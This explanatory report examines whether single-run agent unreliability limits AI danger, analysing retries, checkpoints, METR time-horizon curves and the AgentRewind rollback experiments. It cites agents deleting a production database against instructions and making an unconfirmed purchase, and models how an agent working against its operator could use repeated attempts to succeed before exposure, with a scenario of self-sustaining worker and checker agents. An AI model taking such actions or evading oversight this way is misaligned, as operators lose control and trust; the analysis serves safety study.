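# Retries, checkpoints and redundancy as ways around single-run agent unreliability

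## The argument from unreliable runs, and the ways around it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as browsing websites, editing files, running programs, sending messages and making payments. This software, called the *harness*, carries out the actions in the model's output, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle. A *run* is an agent's single continuous attempt at a task, from the start until it succeeds, fails or is cut off. The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts the agent, pays for it and can stop it.

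The same agent can finish a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Most failures waste little more than time and money. A *tail failure* is a rare run that ends far worse than a typical one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite two examples: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without its user's confirmation.

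Operators can cope with unreliable runs by restarting those that fail. They can also save a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the agent's context, its environment or both. A *rollback* returns to that checkpoint and discards whatever happened since. Operators can take a vote across the results of several runs, or start many runs in parallel and keep the best. They can also use a *supervisor*, a second agent or program that watches a working agent and can correct, block or stop it. Most of these methods need a *verifier*, which is the test suite, proof checker, person or other model that decides whether a result is acceptable. An agent acting against its operator's wishes could in principle use the same methods for its own ends.

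### The argument and who makes it

Some people take the unreliability of single runs as a reason to expect limited danger from agents that work alone for long periods. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent can do serious harm on its own only if it stays competent, without a break, through a long piece of work.
2. Single runs of current agents often fail on long work, and sometimes fail badly.
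3. So the harm that agents can do on their own is limited for as long as their runs stay unreliable.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "without a break". If several failing runs can together produce one competent piece of work, the first premise is false as stated, and evidence for the second cannot establish the conclusion, however strong it is.

Well-known sceptics mostly assert the second premise and draw a conclusion about usefulness rather than danger. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, points out in *AI Agents Hype versus Reality Redux* (2025) that generative AI is always stochastic, so agents will work some of the time and give strange results the rest. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, he cites a bookkeeping benchmark built on a year of real account data as evidence that agents' errors "tend to compound over time". The Yale Review's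 *Jagged Intelligence* describes a similar pattern in AI systems generally, which do extremely well until they fail, often unexpectedly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closer to this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a "capability-reliability gap" as a major barrier to useful agents. They predict that market forces will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". This is a prediction about what companies will choose to deploy. They do not infer that an escaped agent would be harmless, and they treat that case separately as a misalignment risk. Their control techniques include redundancy in critical components, reversible actions, and simple, reliable systems that oversee capable but unreliable ones. An operator who wanted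 a month of competent work from unreliable runs would use much the same techniques. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes several of the essay's claims, including that control without alignment is enough.

Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* calls consistency and the avoidance of costly failures critical to whether AI models will disempower or harm people at scale. An agent that loses track of its plans is more likely to cause damage by accident, but it is also less able to seize control of anything.

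The fullest statement of the argument is a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and projects that month-long autonomous plans will not have a 50% chance of success until about January 2029. It concludes that the economics favour short, checked deployments and "buy meaningful time for safety work". Its dates are probably too late, because they assume that the task length agents can handle doubles every seven months. METR, the evaluation group behind the underlying data, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

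The post also contains the main objection to its own conclusion. In one of its scenarios, a worker agent and a checker agent set up a freelance business and live off the income. Setting up the business counts as a plan of about 160 human hours, which a late-2027 agent in the model completes 16% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 83%. The post still classes the pair as a nuisance because it would fail at most of its later month-long plans. But those plans have the same length and the same 16% success rate as the setup plan, which the pair can attempt ten times in the model. The pair could attempt the later plans ten times too, unless a failed attempt does much more harm once the business exists.

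### Two ways to count repeated runs

The step from 16% to 83% uses a standard formula. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p in every run, and the runs are independent, then the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, called *pass@k*, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k runs succeed, called *pass^k*, is p^k. With p = 0.6 and k = 5, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who wants one working patch and can recognise it, while pass^5 is the relevant one for an airline whose agent handles the same refund request from five customers.

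Both figures assume that runs are independent, which an average success rate can't show. A second agent might always solve 60% of the tasks in a test and never solve the other 40%. Its average would also be 60%, but running each task five times would add nothing because every run would succeed and fail on the same tasks. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would both stay at 60%. The two agents would tie on a leaderboard, although restarting would bring only the first close to 100%.

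Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar contrast from the point of view of a company deploying an agent. They prefer an agent that always fails on the same tasks to one that fails at random, because the company can find out which tasks the agent cannot do and avoid giving it those. But someone who can repeat runs and check the results should prefer the agent that fails at random.

### What repeated runs of real agents look like

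To find out where real agents fall, Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each task from two benchmarks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They set the sampling temperature to zero where the model allowed it, to minimize randomness in word choice.

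Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent with fixed failures from the example above would score 1. The agent that fails at random 40% of the time has a true score of 0.04, but with only five runs per task its measured score would average about 0.23, because small samples tend to be more lopsided than the underlying probabilities. Measured scores therefore, if anything, make agents look more consistent than they are.

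Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and the accuracy of the agent's own confidence. It improved only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of tackling a task and does not use the same one each time.

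In *New Paper*, a post announcing an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue, and they doubt that agents are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the previous one.

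This evidence supports the premise that single runs fail, though the runs were short, with a time limit of ten minutes per task on GAIA and five on τ-bench, and each benchmark was run with one harness. It gives less support to the conclusion about danger, because low outcome consistency means that an agent fails at a task in one run and solves it in another, and a restart can fix such failures.

For each agent, the researchers estimate how often it breaks a rule, such as by charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and how severe the breach is on a scale up to 1. The safety score is one minus the product of the two. They report it separately from the overall average because violations are rare but potentially severe. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99% of tasks and caused the worst possible harm in the remaining 1% would score 0.99, and including that score in the average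 would make the agent look better. In the study's results, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most breaches were low to moderate in severity, with wrong charges and refunds the most common. Another language model judged the violations, which the researchers list as a weakness.

A second study shows more directly how far failures recur. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, on a benchmark called OSWorld. They ran one strong agent, Agent S3 with OpenAI's GPT-5, ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. In a separate three-run baseline, GPT-5 with Agent S3's settings succeeded in about 58% of single runs, which makes it possible to compare the measured figures with the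 two idealised agents:

| Agent with a 58% single-run success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at random on every task | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Always fails on the same tasks | 58% | 58% |
| Measured by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | about 78% | about 36% |

The real agent falls between the two. A restart can help on the roughly 42% of tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, but probably not on the 22% that it failed in all ten runs.

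The researchers tried to remove the variation between runs by removing randomness from three smaller open models, with mixed results. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for OpenCUA and fell from 22% to 17% for Qwen. Cosmetic changes to the screen affected a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 61% of tasks in all three runs on an unchanged desktop and 56% when two of the three runs had an altered one.

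They also let GPT-5 retry up to five times without explaining what had gone wrong, which raised its success rate from 58% to about 65%. When a simulated user with access to the evaluation results explained the failure before each retry, the rate rose to 73%. Rewriting the instructions beforehand to spell out the criteria for success raised the rate for a single run to 68%, higher than with unexplained retries. Part of the apparent unreliability therefore came from misreading vague instructions in the same way across runs, which repetition does little to fix.

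### Four conditions for a workaround

Restarts, rollbacks, votes and supervisors can make up for bad runs only if four conditions hold. Failures must not recur from one run to the next, a person or program must detect them, and their effects must be reversible. Whoever runs the agent must also have the resources to try again.

In the OSWorld results, the first of these holds for some tasks but not for others. Switching to a different model may help less than expected. Rabanser and colleagues point out that language-model agents often share training data and so fail in similar ways, whereas the classical results on voting assume independent errors. They ask for a taxonomy of agent failures that separates transient errors, which a retry corrects, from persistent ones that reflect a systematic blind spot.

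Failures are easy to notice where a test suite or proof checker exists. Elsewhere, the cheapest verifier is the agent itself, but it judges its own work poorly. When Rabanser and colleagues prompted agents to rate their confidence after each task on τ-bench, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to do so. A second model can do the checking, but it may miss the same errors as the first. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* illustrates this with assumed numbers. In its example, a checker catches 90% of failures if its errors are independent of the worker's, but only 45% if the errors are half correlated. In the correlated case, if half the worker's results are good before checking, 64% of those that pass the check are good. A supervisor built from a language model has the same problem, and so does a second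 supervisor added to check the first.

Rollback can restore files, databases and the agent's own context if the checkpoint contains what matters. Rabanser and colleagues consider it an open question what a sufficient checkpoint would contain, because an agent's state includes inferences and plans as well as data. Rollback cannot undo *irreversible effects*, such as a message already sent or a payment already made, and these make retries risky as well as costly. If one run in a hundred ends in an irreversible tail failure, ten runs have an almost 10% chance of producing at least one. Ten runs may be necessary to reduce the ordinary failure rate, so a method that makes an agent more productive can also make an accident more likely.

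Retrying a task adds the cost of running the model and of checking the results. In an example from *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a task that would take a person two weeks needs 3.1 attempts on average, at a total of about $4,300 for the model and $7,400 for human review, compared with $12,000 for a person to do the work. Across the post's parameter ranges, review makes up 45% to 70% of the total, so cheaper models alone do not make long tasks cheap. But once running a model costs next to nothing, letting an agent retry unwatched is cheaper than paying someone to watch it. Splitting up the work also saves money when a task divides cleanly. In *Agent Economics* (2026), the earlier post in the series, splitting such a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces lowers the modelled cost from 4.3 times that of a human to between one and two times. None of these costs come from observed deployments.

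### Goals that need one success and goals that one slip ruins

How much retries help depends on the goal. Someone looking for a proof, a working program or a way into a computer network needs only one success, and failed attempts don't count against it. The relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with every attempt as long as the chance of success per attempt, p, is above zero. Other goals, such as keeping a secret or running a system that must never go down, fail if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes 500 steps in a row only 0.7% of the time. To have a 50% chance, it would need to get each step right with probability 0.9986.

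Most long tasks are less likely to fail than that calculation suggests, because a mistake rarely ruins the task immediately. If a verifier catches every wrong step and a rollback undoes it, the same agent needs about 505 step attempts to complete the 500 steps. If nobody checks until the end, but failed runs leave no damage behind, the operator needs about 150 complete runs on average. The chance of success stays at 0.7% only when a mistake makes the goal permanently unreachable.

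An agent working against its operator may face both kinds of goal at once, because it needs one attempt to succeed and must avoid exposure in every attempt before that. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, exposes the agent with probability e, and otherwise fails without consequence. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of success before exposure is s / (s + e). For s = 16%, the figure from the freelance-business scenario, this is 62% if e = 10% and 24% if e = 50%. GAIA, τ-bench and OSWorld estimate how often agents succeed, but not how often a failed attempt would expose them.

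## Restarting failed runs: what METR's task data imply

The number of attempts an agent needs to complete a long task depends on how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The most widely used data on this come from METR, which measures each agent's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

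### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length. It then runs an agent on each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and scores the results automatically. As Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

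A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In all the calculations below, an hour means an hour of human work. The people METR times know little about the task beforehand, so their two hours are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

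Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times are guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

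The human completion times are another source of error. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with various assumptions about these times. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. By contrast, when METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, the new estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals.

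### A constant chance of failure

A horizon gives one point on a curve. To work out the cost of restarts, an operator also needs the curve's shape, which depends on the *hazard rate*: the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

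S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon. Success halves with every additional h of work, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life.

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them ends the attempt, so the chance of finishing the task is the product of the chances of finishing each subtask. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

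If that is right, much of the recovery could come from outside the agent. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 2^(−8), or 1 in 256, chance of completing an eight-hour task, so an operator who restarted from the beginning after every failure would need 256 attempts on average. If the operator instead checked the work after each hour, saved a checkpoint when it was correct and returned to the previous checkpoint when it wasn't, each hour of the task would take two attempts on average, and the whole task would take about 16 one-hour attempts.

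The gap widens quickly with task length. A 16-hour task needs 65,536 full restarts but only 32 one-hour attempts. The gap narrows just as quickly when models improve, because doubling the horizon reduces the number of full restarts to its square root. An agent with a two-hour horizon needs 16 attempts at the eight-hour task, or about 11 one-hour attempts with checkpoints. Full restarts also have a speed advantage because an operator can run them all at once, while each checkpointed hour has to wait for the one before it.

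The figure of 16 assumes a perfect verifier, independent retries and no lasting damage from a failed hour. All three assumptions may fail for real agents, and experiments with AgentRewind, a rollback system, give some idea of how much of the benefit remains.

The calculation also requires a way to judge unfinished work. METR excludes tasks that people could trivially split into independent pieces. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. Checkpoints can still work here, because each hour can build on the last. But a bad decision in the second hour may not show until the seventh, and the operator then has to go back five hours instead of one.

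Open-ended work is harder still to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. An operator who wanted hourly checkpoints on work like this would probably have to pay a person to check it.

### A chance of failure that declines

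Ord noticed in 2025 that people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was above 20%. In early 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the same as Ord's curve. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls over time, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model.

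In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord concluded that his original hypothesis was probably wrong, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. Most values of k were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people, and they changed little as models improved. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but those rates did not fall any faster as the task went on.

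The Effective Altruism Forum post on the economics of agents uses k = 0.7. With that value, the agent with a one-hour horizon completes the eight-hour task about 5% of the time, and full restarts take about 20 attempts instead of 256. The table shows the average hours of work the agent must attempt if the operator checks at various intervals and repeats each failed interval until it passes. It counts every failed attempt at full length and, for k = 0.7, assumes that every new attempt begins at the high hazard rate of a fresh start.

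| Verified checkpoint | Constant hazard rate | Declining hazard rate (k = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 2,048 hours | 156 hours |
| Every 4 hours | 128 hours | 50 hours |
| Every 2 hours | 32 hours | 25 hours |
| Every hour | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Every 30 minutes | 11 hours | 12 hours |

Full restarts take much less work if the hazard rate declines, but still about ten times as much as hourly checkpoints. Checking more often than once an hour saves only four or five hours of the agent's work and raises the number of checks from 16 to about 24, so it is worthwhile only if each check takes little effort.

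### How well the data pin down the curve

One way to test the shape is to compare a model's horizons at two success rates. METR originally put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. Starting from the 59-minute figure, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.7 predicts 12. The measured 15 minutes falls between them, and k = 0.83 would match it.

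This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both horizons come from the logistic curve that METR fitted. Their ratio gives the slope of that curve but cannot show whether a logistic curve was the right choice. That choice matters a lot for restarts. At eight times the 50% horizon, a logistic curve through both horizons gives a success rate of 11%, or about 9 attempts per success, while a Weibull curve through the same points gives 2%, or about 48 attempts.

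The fitted curve can also differ from the results behind it. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. Yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the two- to four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. METR had only six samples in that range, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

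Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that the logistic curve fits slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the data are not enough to decide between them. The two curves differ most for very short and very long tasks. At 99% reliability, for example, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one.

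Figures from outside METR also suggest that success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which would have given 21% for the longer tasks. The October figures imply a k of about 0.44. The March figures were much lower, at 23% and 13%, but imply a similar k of about 0.47. All of these success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, though, and the longer tasks may involve different kinds of work from the shorter ones.

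Checkpoints make most of this uncertainty unimportant. Take a month of work, or 160 hours, and an agent with Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. With a constant hazard rate and a 12-hour horizon, the agent would need about 10,000 full restarts. The table shows what happens with k = 0.7 across METR's confidence interval:

| 50% horizon | Full restarts of a 160-hour task | Ten-hour attempts with verified checkpoints |
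|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 1,900 | 47 |
| 12 hours | 70 | 29 |
| 66 hours | 4 | 19 |

These data don't show whether restarting a month-long task from scratch is practical, because it could take 4 attempts or 10,000. With a good check every ten hours, the task would take a few dozen short attempts on either curve, but such checks may not exist for it.

### Fresh agents and repeated pieces

The forum post argues that if the hazard rate declines over a task, splitting a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than having one agent retry the whole plan, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial rate.

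The claim is correct if nobody repeats a failed piece. In the eight-hour example, if eight fresh agents each attempt one hour of the work once, all eight succeed 1 time in 256, while a single agent completes the whole task 5% of the time. But in the post, the single agent gets several attempts and the group gets only one. If a verifier checks each hour and a fresh agent repeats any hour that fails, the group needs about 16 one-hour attempts, while the single agent needs about 20 eight-hour attempts.

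The post's own figures give the same result. In one example, agents with a 40-hour horizon attempt a 160-hour plan split into ten pieces. Each piece succeeds 69% of the time, so all ten succeed on the first attempt only 2.6% of the time, compared with 16% for one agent attempting the whole plan. Elsewhere in the post, agents trade ten short jobs and retry each one until it succeeds. According to the post, this chain almost certainly finishes, after the equivalent of about 230 hours. A single agent that kept restarting the whole plan would need about 1,000 hours on average.

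The post treats the chain of jobs as a separate case because no single agent in it holds a coherent long-term plan. That matters when asking what such a group of agents would be trying to do. But an operator could still write the plan down and hand out the pieces, and a simple program could track which pieces have passed.

If the hazard rate declines because an agent learns about the task as it works, a fresh agent starts without that knowledge. A checkpoint that stores the agent's context as well as its files might preserve it. If it preserved all of it, the eight-hour task would take about 12 one-hour attempts instead of 16.

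### Hard tasks or unlucky runs

All these calculations treat the curve as a description of what happens during a run. But in METR's data, an agent's success rates at one hour and at eight hours come from different sets of tasks, and the curves do not follow any single task from hour to hour.

A declining hazard rate can therefore appear even if the risk of failure doesn't fall during any individual run. Suppose an agent finds some kinds of task easy and others hard, with a constant hazard rate for each kind. The longer tasks it completes are almost all of the easy kind, for which the success rate falls slowly with length, so the overall curve flattens. Ord's Forethought essay notes that if people differ in ability, their combined success rate likewise falls more slowly than an exponential, even if each person's hazard rate is constant. The same could be true of OpenAI's research tasks, where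 agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

The same doubt applies to a constant hazard rate. Suppose that every hour of work has a 50% chance of containing a step that the agent can never do. The average success rate would then halve with each extra hour of task length, as in Ord's original model. But the agent would solve the same 1 in 256 eight-hour tasks every time, like the agent with fixed failures in the earlier comparison. Neither restarts nor checkpoints would help with the other 255.

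*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. The paper reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, though it rose steadily elsewhere. If agents had a constant chance of failing in each minute, a 30-minute task would expose them to 15 times as much risk as a 2-minute one. This suggests that operators who cut half-hour pieces of work into much shorter ones may not make each piece more reliable.

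Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish hard tasks from unlucky runs. METR gives a breakdown for GPT-5, which at the time had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same outcome on only 3% of tasks, but the actual share was about two-thirds. Restarts would therefore raise the share of tasks solved from about 50% to about 67%, compared with nearly 100% if runs were independent.

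The effect on longer work could be severe. Suppose a task has eight pieces, each as long as the agent's horizon. Each piece independently has a one-third chance of being impossible for the agent, a one-third chance of being certain to succeed, and a one-third chance of succeeding half the time. A single run still succeeds 1 time in 256, as it does with a constant hazard rate. With perfect checkpoints and unlimited retries, the agent finishes only about 4% of such tasks, because the rest contain at least one impossible piece. This is ten times the success rate of a single run, but with a constant hazard rate the agent would finish every task.

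The true figure is probably higher than 4%. Pieces of the same project tend to require similar skills, so the impossible ones should cluster in certain projects, leaving more projects with none. Newer models can also do many tasks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could not. But a newer model attempting longer projects may also be unable to do a third of the pieces.

In this model, operators also learn from failures whether the agent can do a piece at all. The chance that it can't is 67% after one failed attempt and 89% after three. After three failures, it makes more sense to change something, such as the model, the instructions or the way the work is divided, than to restart again. The OSWorld experiments are consistent with this, since GPT-5 gained about twice as much from retries when someone explained what had gone wrong.

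The "always fails" label is based on only a handful of runs per task. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail six times in a row more than half the time, so GPT-5 might solve some of its impossible third in 10 or 20 attempts. METR publishes its raw data, so others could repeat the breakdown for newer models and longer tasks, but they would need many more than six runs per task to distinguish rarely solved tasks from impossible ones.

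## Rolling back to a saved state: the AgentRewind experiments

The checkpoint calculations assumed that an operator can return to a correct earlier state and that a failed attempt leaves no damage behind. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this possible for agents working with files on a computer. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system raised the share of long engineering tasks completed from 62% to 88%.

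### How a rewind works

AgentRewind records everything that passes between the agent and its *workspace*, the folder that holds the task's files. Each time the model produces an output, the system saves a checkpoint of the files and the agent's context, which is all the text the model has to work from. It stores the files in a repository outside the workspace using git, a common tool for tracking versions.

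The agent itself chooses when to go back and how far. It has two extra tools for this, and a rewind takes four steps:

1. The agent calls the first tool, which lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did after each one and which files changed.
2. It picks a checkpoint with the second tool and writes a note to carry back, for example about which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.
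3. The system stops the run, returns the files to their state at the checkpoint and removes everything later from the context.
4. A new process loads the restored context, adds the notes from this and all earlier rewinds, and continues from there.

The system reads the old outputs and results from a log instead of redoing the work that came before the checkpoint, so it does not resend any request that the agent sent to a website during that work.

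### MettleBench and the four strategies

To test the system, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 tasks adapted from five existing engineering benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The agent never sees this checklist. When it submits its work, it receives a plain-language description of the first requirement the work fails, and it can try again. A run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail at the same one. Runs have no limit on time or number of steps.

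In one task, the agent takes over a code repository after a security incident. It has to remove leaked passwords from the repository's whole history and also recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. The lost work survives only as old versions that no branch points to. Removing the passwords for good means purging versions like these, so an agent that purges first destroys the work it was supposed to recover.

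A language model wrote the tasks and their checks, and the researchers reviewed each one. They kept a task only if one script could solve it without going back and a second script, which did the steps in the wrong order, failed. Every task can therefore be done without rollback, but each has at least one place where the wrong order breaks something. Rollback is probably more useful on such tasks than on ordinary work.

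The researchers compared four strategies, which differ mainly in what happens after a rejected submission. They ran each one three times on every task:

| Strategy | What the agent can do | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keep working from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | Start again with clean files, an empty context and a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
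| Action reviewer | Continue, but a second model can block any action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | Continue, or return to an earlier checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, rewinding eliminated about two-thirds of the failures that occurred when the agent simply continued. Restarts, which are much simpler, achieved most of that gain. Rewinding added 10 points over restarts for GPT-5.4 and 8 for GPT-5.4 mini, but the 8-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A better model also mattered more than a better recovery method, since GPT-5.4 mini with rewinding completed fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 without it.

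Restarting had stopped helping on some tasks. With GPT-5.4, 74 of the 82 tasks had the same outcome in all three restart runs. Together with the average success rate, this implies that 13 to 15 tasks failed every time. Yet some model could solve at least 79 of the 82 under some strategy, so some tasks that keep failing after many restarts may need a different model or a different way of recovering.

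Rewinding helped modestly on tasks where the continuing agent's runs were short, and much more where they were longer. In two other harnesses, it raised the success rate from 59% to 82% and from 67% to 83%.

Rewinding had a much smaller advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks that the researchers did not design. It solved 74 tasks (83.1%), only four more than continuing, which solved 70 (78.7%). Restarting with notes solved 63 (70.8%), so it did worse than continuing, the reverse of the result on MettleBench. Restarting discards correct work along with the mistakes, which probably does more harm than good when the mistakes are easy to repair in place.

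### One mistake under three strategies

Zhuang and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.4 mini worked on Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent had to repair its code for reading FITS, a file format for astronomical images, and then generate a catalogue of a set of files. Six of those files were deliberately malformed to test that the library rejects bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

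The continuing agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, so the program overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. The agent then made new malformed files, which the library properly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent met 9 of the 10 requirements and had no way to meet the last one.

The restarting agent got the original files back with each restart but lost its repairs to the library. Over 26 restarts, it damaged the malformed files again in some attempts and left out a changelog entry or an incomplete record in others. Its last attempt met 8 requirements.

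The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the catalogue program. It then rolled back to just before it ran the program, which restored the six files and kept the repairs. It retained a note from the first try that the setting was destructive. On the second try it chose the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

The researchers presumably picked this case because it shows their system at its best. But it does show why a well-placed checkpoint can beat both alternatives. The damage was beyond repair, but it came after good work that would have taken a person hours.

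### Why files and context have to go back together

The researchers also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, again with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| What a rewind restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context, with notes | 87.8% |
| Files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without notes | 51.2% |
| Context only, with notes | 43.9% |
| No rewinding (Continue) | 62.2% |

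Restoring the context without the files was worse than having no rollback, because the agent then works from a false description of its surroundings. Its context may show a file that no longer exists, and the agent could learn this only from its own note. Restoring the files without the context works better, perhaps because the agent can still see what it did and check the files again, but it scores only about four points higher than continuing without a rollback.

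Rolling back without notes also did worse than continuing. The model ran at temperature zero, so without a note to make the second attempt different, it tends to repeat its mistake when given the same context and files. The run ends after five failures at one requirement.

In another experiment, the researchers took 50 runs in which the continuing agent had got stuck and made two identical copies of each. Both copies were told to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The copies that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks (15 of 50), against 8% for those that could not. This comparison is cleaner than the main one because neither side could benefit from a luckier start. Even with rewinding, though, most of the badly stuck runs stayed stuck. Agents in the main comparison gained more from rewinding, possibly because they could go back at the first sign of trouble.

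### A reviewer that made things worse

The strategy with an action reviewer was meant to prevent damage rather than undo it. A small model called AgentDoG checked each action before it ran, and the system blocked any that AgentDoG classified as unsafe. This cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 34% but made little difference to the smaller agent model's.

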